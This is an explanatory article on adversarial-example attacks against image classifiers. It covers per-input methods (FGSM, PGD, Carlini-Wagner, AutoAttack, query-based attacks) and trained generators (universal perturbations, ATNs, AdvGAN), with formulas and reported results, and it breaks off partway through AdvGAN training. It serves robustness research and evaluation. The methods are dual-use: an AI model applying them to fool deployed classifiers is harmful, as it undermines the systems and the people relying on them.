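# Generative and per-input optimisation methods for constructing adversarial examples

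## What are the two ways to construct an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or created to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer where a person would still give the right one. In the best-known cases, someone makes faint changes to the pixels of a photograph, and an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories) picks the wrong category, although the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers construct such inputs to find out how easily models fail and to train more robust ones.

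*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the practice of constructing adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled simple spam filters by deliberately changing the text of e-mails. The term "adversarial example" came about ten years later, when Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks, the many-layered models used in modern image recognition, fail under surprisingly small changes to their inputs.

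An attacker can run a separate search for each input, adjusting the input until the model errs. Alternatively, the attacker can train a second neural network, a generator, to turn any input into an adversarial one in a single pass. Researchers often call attacks with a trained generator "generative", but they also use the word for a different kind of attack, which searches with the help of an image-generating model. This causes a lot of confusion.

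### One classifier, one photograph

An attacker wants ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to mislabel a photograph that it labels correctly. At 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the photograph is a list $x$ of 150,528 numbers. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a second list of the same length, and succeeds if $f(x+\delta) \neq y$, where $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the correct label.

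With no limit on $\delta$, the task would be trivial, since the attacker could swap in a picture of something else. Most work therefore limits the size of the perturbation to a budget $\varepsilon$, measured with a norm, which is a formula for the size of a list of numbers. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, uses the L∞ norm with $\varepsilon = 16/255$, so no value may change by more than 16 on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255.

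A budget is meaningful only if its norm is specified, because a change can be small in one norm and large in another. If colours are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker who shifts all 150,528 values by 16/255 stays within an L∞ budget of 16/255, but the change has an L2 norm of about 24. Flipping a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of just 1, but the change is about sixteen times the L∞ budget.

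Neither norm matches human perception very well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, call such norms an unreliable guide to whether people will notice a change. Some attackers drop the budget and make unrestricted adversarial examples, which may be far from any given photograph as long as their true label stays clear.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make the model give a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are usually much harder. Wang and colleagues, for example, allow 300 search steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones.

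Attacks also differ in the attacker's access to the target model, the model to be fooled. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel. With black-box access, the attacker has neither parameters nor gradients. Wang and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can send the model inputs and read its answers, while Zhang and colleagues call this "gray-box" and acknowledge that they depart from the traditional classification.

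A black-box attacker who cannot send queries, or prefers not to, can work on a surrogate model, which stands in for the target and which the attacker can inspect. The attacker hopes that the result will transfer, meaning that it will also fool a model that was not used to construct it, but often it does not. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate for I-FGSM, a basic attack that takes small gradient steps on the pixels. The results fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of photographs, VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5%, and ViT, a classifier with the quite different transformer design, on 7.5%.

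These percentages are attack success rates, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works within a stated number of tries. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial example that the target model mislabels, and their formula, read literally, includes photographs that the model already mislabelled before the attack. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, ran eleven classifiers on a standard set of 1,000 photographs and measured accuracies between 76.5% and 97.0% before any attack. By the literal formula, an attacker who did nothing would score between 3% and 23.5% on these classifiers.

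In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) use a different denominator. They define the "fooling rate" as the share of adversarial examples that fool the target, out of those that fooled the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate on 500 of 1,000 photographs, and the target on 400 of those 500, the fooling rate is 80%, but the success rate over all 1,000 could be as low as 40%.

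### The two problems side by side

Both ways of constructing adversarial examples maximise the same quantity, the loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. They differ in what the attacker is free to choose. In per-input optimisation it is the perturbation for one photograph:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

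The unknowns are the 150,528 entries of $\delta$. The solution serves this $x$ only, and for the next photograph the attacker starts again.

With a generator $G_\theta$, a network whose parameters are $\theta$, the attacker chooses the parameters:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \ell\big(f(x+G_\theta(x)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G_\theta(x)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs and labels from a data distribution $D$, in practice a training set. After training fixes $\theta$, the attacker can compute a perturbation for a new photograph without further search. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss towards the chosen label in both problems. For a transfer attack, $f$ is the surrogate in both.

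For any single photograph, the best possible $\delta$ achieves at least as much loss as $G_\theta(x)$, because the generator's output is one of the perturbations that the search could have picked. The per-input optimum, averaged over $D$, is therefore an upper bound on the generator's average loss. The generator can reach this bound only if one set of parameters gives (almost) every photograph its own best perturbation. The amount by which it falls short is the amortisation gap. Amortisation here means optimising once, in training, instead of once per input. *GENADA* (2026), a paper on attacking time-series models, describes the saving as one forward pass through a trained generator instead of an iterative attack's $T$ backward passes through the model for each input.

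However, the inequality is guaranteed only for the exact optimum. Real searches stop early, so a good generator may beat a search that was cut short. The inequality also applies only to the model used in the loss, so it doesn't determine which kind of adversarial example will do better against a different model.

Amortisation can go further. Gu and colleagues describe generators that receive a fixed sample of random noise instead of the photograph. Such a generator has only one output, a universal perturbation, which the attacker adds to every image. *Dual-Flow* (2025) groups universal perturbations and generators together as "instance-agnostic" attacks and calls per-input optimisation "instance-specific". The term "instance-agnostic" can mislead, since most generators produce a different perturbation for each photograph. It applies to both kinds of attack because the attacker optimises nothing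 for the particular image.

### Two meanings of "generative"

The space the attacker searches is a separate choice from when the optimisation happens. The attacker can change pixel values directly or work through a model that has already learned what photographs look like. A diffusion model, for instance, produces pictures by removing noise step by step from a compact internal code, the latent. If the attacker alters the latent and lets the model finish the picture, the result tends to look natural, with changes in texture and shape instead of the noise a pixel attack adds. The attacker does not need to train a generator to do this.

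Setting the two distinctions across each other gives four kinds of attack.

| | Search over pixels | Search through a model of realistic images |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimised afresh for each input** | I-FGSM: small gradient steps on one photograph | DiffAttack: adjusts the latent of one photograph in a ready-made diffusion model |
| **Optimised once, in training** | GAP: a network trained to output $\delta$ | *Dual-Flow*: an instance-agnostic attack built on flows |

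GAP (Generative Adversarial Perturbations), which Poursaeed and colleagues introduced in 2018, matches the generator formula above almost exactly. *Dual-Flow* is in its cell because it describes its method as an instance-agnostic attack by "flow optimization", where a flow is a learned path between noise and images. AdvGAN, another early method that Gu and colleagues describe, blurs the border between the columns because its training uses a model of realism. This model is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real photographs from altered ones. AdvGAN still fits best beside GAP because its generator outputs pixels.

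Researchers disagree about how to classify DiffAttack. Wang and colleagues define generation-based attacks as those that train a generator to craft adversarial examples, and they list DiffAttack among them. But DiffAttack doesn't train a generator. Chen and colleagues, who devised it, use the public Stable Diffusion model unchanged and optimise the latent of each photograph separately for 30 iterations. They call their method "essentially an iterative optimization approach" and contrast it with attacks that do train a generator. DiffAttack fits neither Gu and colleagues' optimisation-based class, which excludes additional generative models, nor their generation-based class, which has a training stage.

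Chen and colleagues are right under the definition that Wang and colleagues give. The listing makes sense only if "generation-based" means "uses a generative model", which is a different but also reasonable category.

Classing DiffAttack as generation-based affects which attacks it is compared with, since Wang and colleagues advise comparing attacks within a category because comparisons across categories may mislead. Among the seven untargeted attacks they class as generation-based, DiffAttack ranks fifth, with an average success rate of 48.2% over thirteen models and defences, while the leader averages 75.1%. Among their gradient-based attacks, which optimise per input as DiffAttack does, the averages range from 27.7% to 77.5%, and DiffAttack would fall near the middle. The label can also lead readers to expect DiffAttack to be fast, since Zhang and colleagues list rapid generation among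 the advantages of generative models as a group, but Chen and colleagues name heavy computation as a limitation of DiffAttack.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The first thing to equalise in a comparison is the budget, which is hard when one of the attacks has none. Chen and colleagues compared DiffAttack with several trained generators, using VGG-19 as the surrogate. DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of the other classifiers to 38.2%, while the best generator reduced it to 50.2%. However, DiffAttack had no norm limit, and the generators had a budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. Pixel-based searches elsewhere in the paper had a budget of 16, but the generators were given a lower one because they distorted the images badly at 16.

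An alternative is to compare attacks whose images look equally natural. Chen and colleagues measure naturalness with FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images, where lower means closer to ordinary photographs. A combination of three pixel-based techniques reduced classifier accuracy to 26.2%, compared with 38.2% for DiffAttack, but its FID was 104.5, compared with DiffAttack's 63.9. When they removed the constraints that keep DiffAttack's images close to the originals, DiffAttack reduced accuracy to 25.5% at an FID of 96.2, narrowly beating the combination. The ranking therefore depended on how much visible distortion each attack was allowed.

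A fair comparison between a generator and a per-input search counts the access used to train the generator. A trained generator can look like a black-box tool because it needs no gradients to run, even if its training used the target model's gradients. The per-input search should therefore get whatever the generator was trained with, whether that was the target model's gradients or a surrogate model.

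Per-input optimisation over pixels needs only the photograph under attack as data, whereas a generator needs a training set. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) compares per-input attacks with two targeted generators, TTP and C-GSP. TTP requires a separate network for each target label and each surrogate. With 1,000 labels and four surrogates, that would mean 4,000 networks, so the comparison covers ten labels instead. C-GSP handles all ten with a single network, trained on the full training set of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that most of this research uses. Methods that search through an image model also rely on data, because the model itself was trained on a great many pictures.

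The number of tries can greatly affect an attack's success rate. Many attacks restart from different random perturbations and keep whichever result works. If one try succeeds with probability 30%, and the tries are independent, ten tries succeed with probability $1-0.7^{10}$, about 97%. Real tries on the same photograph are rarely independent, since every attempt fails on some photographs, but a success rate after ten restarts is still not comparable with one after a single pass. A generator can also have several tries if it takes random noise as input along with the photograph.

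An attack's compute depends on more than its number of tries. In the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, the pixel-based gradient attacks took 10 steps, DiffAttack took 30 and PerC-AL took 1,000, but a step through a diffusion model takes far more compute than a step through a classifier alone. Wang and colleagues observe that many recent attacks gain their strength by computing gradients on several altered copies of the image at every step, and they ask researchers to report the extra compute. A generator's compute per input has to include its training compute divided by the total number of inputs it will be used on.

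## How does optimising for a single input work?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did not fix a budget in advance. They looked for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps every colour value in the valid range. The condition on the label is the difficult one, because a label changes abruptly and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with a loss, which changes smoothly:

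$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\|+\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a label, here $t$. The constant $c$ sets the penalty for a large perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, and repeated this for different values of $c$. (They describe looking for the smallest $c$ that works, but since $c$ multiplies the size of the perturbation, the largest $c$ that works should give the closest adversarial example.) The method would be exact if the loss were convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

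Even so, the search succeeded on every image tested. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits almost unreadable but left accuracy at 51%, which shows that a perturbation's direction matters far more than its size.

The drawback was cost, since every image needed a full optimisation for every value of $c$.

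### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the whole search with a single gradient computation. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fixes the budget and tries to raise the loss on the correct label as far as the budget allows:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ has one entry per colour value. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so every colour value moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$.

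A model with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose its score is

$$s(x)=2x_1-x_2+3x_3-1.4$$

and it gives one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. For the input $(0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.4)$ the score is $1.0-0.2+1.2-1.4=0.6$. The attacker wants to lower it, with a budget of $\varepsilon=0.15$ in the L∞ norm. The gradient of the score is $(2,-1,3)$ and its sign is $(1,-1,1)$. Subtracting 0.15 times the sign gives $(0.35,\ 0.35,\ 0.25)$, and the new score is $0.7-0.35+0.75-1.4=-0.3$. The label flips.

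The score fell by 0.9, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.15\times(2+1+3)$. No other perturbation within the budget can lower it further, because each input contributes to the score separately and has already moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers it. The smallest budget that can reach the boundary is therefore $0.6/6=0.1$. Random changes are much less effective, since only this one of the eight ways to shift all three inputs up or down by 0.15 takes the score below zero.

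One step is exact for a linear score because the gradient is the same everywhere, so the best direction at the start is still best at the edge of the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. Their logistic regression model for telling 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed by FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.25$.

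The same arithmetic explains why tiny changes to a large image can be harmful. If a linear model has $n$ inputs with an average absolute weight of $m$, an attacker who changes each input by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon mn$. With 150,528 inputs and $m = 0.01$, changing each input by 1/255 can move the score by about 5.9. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

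The evidence on that explanation is mixed. Many networks are made of exactly linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different pieces, and that moving in the FGSM direction changes pieces more often than moving in random directions. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from images to their adversarial versions and found that the network's raw score for the target label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold if the slope changes often but only slightly. Zhang and colleagues note that FGSM remains widely used although researchers dispute the theory behind it.

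### Many small steps

On a curved loss, a gradient is reliable only near the point where the attacker computed it. Suppose the loss depends on the change $\delta$ to a single value as $\delta-4\delta^2$, and the budget is 0.25. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM takes one step to $\delta=0.25$, where the loss has fallen back to 0. The loss peaks at 0.0625, when $\delta=0.125$. A search that computes a new gradient after every step of 0.05 would reach a loss of 0.06.

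In tests by Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of photographs, while I-FGSM, which takes ten smaller steps within the same budget, fooled it on 99.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard form of this search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

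where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. In the L∞ norm, projection clips each value separately. If the budget allows $x_1$ to fall from 0.5 to 0.35 and a step takes it to 0.31, projection sets it back to 0.35. In the L2 norm, projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is $\varepsilon$. The search also clips values to the valid colour range.

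If the steps are too small, the search may run out of them before it gets far from its starting point, and if they are too large, it jumps over peaks. In the curved example, steps of 0.05 take the search to 0.10, then past the peak to 0.15, then back to 0.10, and so on for ever. Halving the step at 0.10 would take it to the peak. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The steps add up to 14, so the search can reach the edge of the budget and still change direction.

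PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget, and each restart uses a new one. Mądry and colleagues tested a digit classifier that they had trained to resist these attacks:

| Attack on the digit classifier | Gradients per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
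| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

A CIFAR-10 classifier with the same kind of training had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An evaluator using only FGSM would have overestimated the classifier's robustness by more than ten percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many points far apart from each other, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better solutions than PGD. Restarts still helped, since 20 starts lowered accuracy by two to three points in the table. Presumably, the losses on some digits cluster around the value where the label changes, so a slightly higher loss is enough to change it.

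### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD answers whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget, to the extent that the search can find one. Carlini and Wagner, a year earlier, had gone back to the original question of how small a perturbation can be. For the L2 norm, they solve

$$\min_{w}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,g(x'),\qquad x'=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big)$$

$$g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

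Here $Z_i$ is the logit for label $i$, the network's raw score before the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The loss $g$ measures how far the logit of the target label $t$ is below the highest logit among the other labels. With $\kappa=0$, the loss stops falling as soon as the two logits are equal, and the optimiser can then focus on shrinking the perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ requires the network to misclassify the input with more confidence.

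The hyperbolic tangent keeps colours in the valid range. Since $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and 1, every value of $w$ gives a valid image, and the attacker can use any optimiser without clipping. Carlini and Wagner mostly used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable. In their formula $c$ multiplies the loss, so they used binary search to find the smallest $c$ that still produced the target label.

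The choice of loss mattered most. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses and called cross-entropy the worst, but three others succeeded less often in their own results. For randomly chosen targets on MNIST, those three, which used probabilities directly, succeeded 44% to 55% of the time, while cross-entropy succeeded every time. Its average L2 perturbation was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the loss they adopted.

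They explain that probabilities work poorly because their gradients vary so much in size. Near the original image, the network gives the correct label such a high probability that the target's probability hardly changes, and the gradient is around $2^{-20}$. Near the closest adversarial example, it is around $2^{-1}$. A $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the optimiser should keep the perturbation small. The difference between two logits changes much more evenly, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

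On an ImageNet classifier with randomly chosen target labels, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images, its iterated version on 99% and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100%. The iterated version needed an average L∞ change of 0.01, and Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needed 0.006, less than two levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Rounding the colours to whole numbers can erase changes this small, so their attack also searches over rounded values.

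Carlini and Wagner's attack improved only modestly on iterated FGSM for the extra compute it needed. They describe it as about ten times slower. When comparing loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimiser steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, though 1,000 steps per round usually came close to the optimum.

### How a failed search looks

An optimiser can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists. Carlini and Wagner showed this with defensive distillation, a training method that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method makes the logits about 100 times larger. The softmax then gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. L-BFGS stopped because it had no gradient to follow. When Carlini and Wagner used a loss on the logits instead,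 their attack succeeded on every image.

Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, a term that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) use in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* for defences that hide a model's meaningful gradients. An evaluator can detect vanishing gradients by counting the zeros in the gradient. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) counted them for a published CIFAR-10 model and found that the gradient was zero for almost every input value. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's labels, made PGD work much better.

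When the loss under PGD levels off, it may only mean that the step size is wrong. The loss typically levels off after a few steps, which Mądry and colleagues took as a sign that the search had found a good maximum. Croce and Hein attacked some of that group's models with 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes. The loss levelled off there too, but a method that adjusted its step size reached a higher loss in every case. A large number of steps is therefore poor evidence of a strong attack.

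Another check compares the gradient-based search with one that does not use gradients. An attacker with gradients has more information and should do at least as well, so if the gradient-free search does better, the gradients are probably misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, compares white-box and black-box results before the main test, with a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy.

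### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on the evaluator's skill in choosing step sizes and losses, so their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings.

The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy, run for 100 steps. It starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. The long first interval lets the search explore before the step size can shrink. APGD also uses momentum, which mixes the previous move into each new one.

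The second attack is APGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form the loss is

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first label is correct, DLR is $-(5-3)/(5-1)=-0.5$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at $-0.5$, while the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and runs it for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.

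The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the closest point to the input at which the label changes, again targeting nine labels in turn. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified, using at most 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein's comparisons suggest that APGD's new step rule contributed less than the choice of loss. They measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, the best ordinary version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Switching to APGD lowered this to 54.00%, while keeping PGD but using Carlini and Wagner's logit loss lowered it to 50.42%. APGD with DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%. DLR's main advantage over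 the logit loss was that it failed less badly. On individual models, the logit loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

A fixed ensemble suited the field because researchers usually test their own defences, and a badly tuned attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Fixed settings leave researchers nothing to tune and make results easier to compare across papers. The four attacks also have different weaknesses, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. AutoAttack quickly exposed weak defences among published models, but Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimal test.

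AutoAttack has nevertheless become the standard robustness evaluation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it "the most reliable robustness evaluation to date". *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still called it the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers.

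*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from a reduced version of AutoAttack that omits FAB, runs 40 steps instead of 100, and uses a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. This error is small given how much computation the reduced version saves, but it could change the order of closely ranked models.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, make the more basic criticism that AutoAttack tests a model at only one budget, when a model that is stronger at that budget may be weaker at another. When they varied the budget, all ten of the ImageNet models they ranked under the L∞ norm moved by at least two places. They also object that AutoAttack's results don't show how close it has come to the worst case, and that evaluators can't trade accuracy for less computation. AutoAttack uses up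 to 7,566 queries, counting both forward and backward passes through the model.

Their alternative is a set of attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, as Szegedy and colleagues did, which gives results for all perturbation budgets at once. They choose the attacks and divide a total number of queries among them to come as close as possible to the best result from a large pool of attacks. With 4,000 queries, the L2 version matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences, and the L∞ version did so on ten. These results are a good reason to report more than one budget, but AutoAttack still did better on three defences under L∞, the norm its users report most often.

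### Searching without gradients

In a score-based attack, an attacker who can only query the model can estimate the slope from its numerical outputs. In the worked example, raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the score from 0.60 to 0.62, so the slope for $x_1$ is 2. Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO), one of the attacks in Wiyatno and colleagues' review, estimates slopes this way, one value at a time. With two queries for each of 150,528 values, a full gradient would take 301,056 queries, so the attacker has to work with a small part of it at each step. Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation (SPSA) randomly changes all the values at once and estimates the whole gradient from two queries. Each estimate is very noisy, so the attacker has to average many of them. Square Attack doesn't estimate gradients, which lets it work within a limit of 5,000 queries.

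Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted label. They can start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original. In the worked example, the attacker could start from $(0,0,0)$, which has a score of $-1.4$, and test points on the straight line to the original, $(0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.4)$. A binary search of ten queries locates the change of label to within a thousandth of the line's length. The label changes at $(0.35,\ 0.14,\ 0.28)$, an L∞ distance of 0.15 from the original, whereas the nearest point on the boundary is 0.1 away. The Boundary Attack reduces this extra distance by trying random moves along the boundary and keeping those that bring the input closer to the original without restoring the correct label.

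Labels alone give much less information per query than scores. If each query reveals only whether the label is still wrong, finding the sign of the gradient for each of a photograph's 150,528 values would take at least that many queries. Practical attacks estimate the direction much more roughly, and the number of queries they need depends on how close the result must be to the original.

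## How does a network learn to produce perturbations?

The simplest generator ignores its input and adds the same perturbation to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one faint pattern can change a classifier's label for most photographs. They look for a perturbation $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\|v\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big)\ge q$$

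Here $q$ is the share of images on which the attacker hopes to fool the classifier. The second condition only requires the predicted label to change, so it also counts an image that the classifier mislabels without the perturbation and labels correctly with it.

Their algorithm starts with $v=0$ and goes through a set of images one at a time. If $v$ already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra perturbation that takes the image across the boundary, adds this to $v$, and projects the result back into the budget. An addition for one image can undo the success on another, so the algorithm makes several passes until $v$ changes the labels of the required share $q$ of images.

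Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 photographs and an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale to find perturbations that changed the labels of 78.3% of new photographs for VGG-16 and 84.0% for ResNet-152. The networks gave most of these photographs one of a few "dominant" labels. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, so a single perturbation can move many different photographs into them.

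### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network $g_\theta$ to read an image and output an adversarial version of it. Each Adversarial Transformation Network (ATN) aims at one target label. Its parameters minimise a loss with two parts, summed over the training images:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_x\ \beta\,L_X\big(g_\theta(x),\,x\big)+L_Y\big(f(g_\theta(x)),\,r(f(x),t)\big)$$

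$L_X$ is the L2 distance between the new image and the original, so minimising it keeps the change small. $L_Y$ is the L2 distance between the classifier's probabilities for the new image and the attacker's target probabilities. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The classifier's parameters stay frozen, but gradients pass through the classifier to reach $\theta$.

Baluja and Fischer use a reranking function $r$ to set the probabilities that the classifier should give the adversarial image. The function puts the target $t$ first and leaves the other labels in their original order. Suppose the classifier gives three labels the probabilities $(0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$ and the target is the third. The function replaces the third entry with 1.5 times the largest, which is 1.05, and then divides every entry by the new total of 1.95, giving about $(0.36,\ 0.10,\ 0.54)$. This is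 meant to distort the image less than asking for a probability of 1 for the target and 0 for everything else, since most of the classifier's ranking can stay as it was. The training images need no labels, because the function uses the classifier's own output.

On MNIST, the classifier ranked the original digit second in at least 91.7% of successful attacks, as intended. The results depended heavily on the weight $\beta$. For one of the three designs tested, lowering $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the success rate from 69.1% to 95.9% but made the digits harder to recognise. Because there is no fixed perturbation budget, a particular image can change a lot even when the average change is small.

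An ATN can produce its output in two ways. A perturbation ATN computes a change and adds it to the original image. An autoencoding ATN regenerates the whole image with the adversarial changes included, similar to an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it.

Baluja and Fischer compared autoencoding networks and perturbation networks on ImageNet, with four target labels. The autoencoding networks succeeded more often, but they lost some fine detail because they could not reproduce sharp edges exactly. They also tended to place their changes where the reconstruction was already poor. In a picture of a dog, many of them barely changed the sky but substantially altered the edges of the dog's face. The perturbation networks preserved the original much better. Although they took each image as input, they produced nearly the same perturbation in the same place every time,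 so they had in effect learned universal perturbations. One of them added a ghostly piece of a soccer ball to every image.

### AdvGAN

An L2 distance is a crude measure of whether an image looks natural. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, therefore trained a discriminator $\mathcal{D}$ alongside the generator $G$. Their method, AdvGAN, has three loss terms:

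$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(f(x+G(x)),\,t\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}=\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathcal{D}(x)+\mathbb{E}_x\log\big(1-\mathcal{D}(x+G(x))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2-c\big)$$

The first term falls as the target model's output moves towards the label $t$. The second is high when the discriminator gives clean images high scores and altered images low ones. The discriminator is trained to maximise this term and the generator to minimise it. The third term penalises only the part of the perturbation's length that exceeds $c$. With $c=2$, a perturbation of length 1.5 adds nothing to the loss and one of length 2.5 adds 0.5. The generator minimises the weighted sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$.

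With the usual alternation between the two networks, a training step goes as follows:

1. The generator computes a perturbation for each image in a batch, and the attacker adds it to the image.
2. The discriminator scores the clean and the altered images, and a gradient step on its parameters improves its ability to separate them.
3. The frozen target model classifies the altered images, which gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$.
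4. The lengths of the perturbations give $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$.
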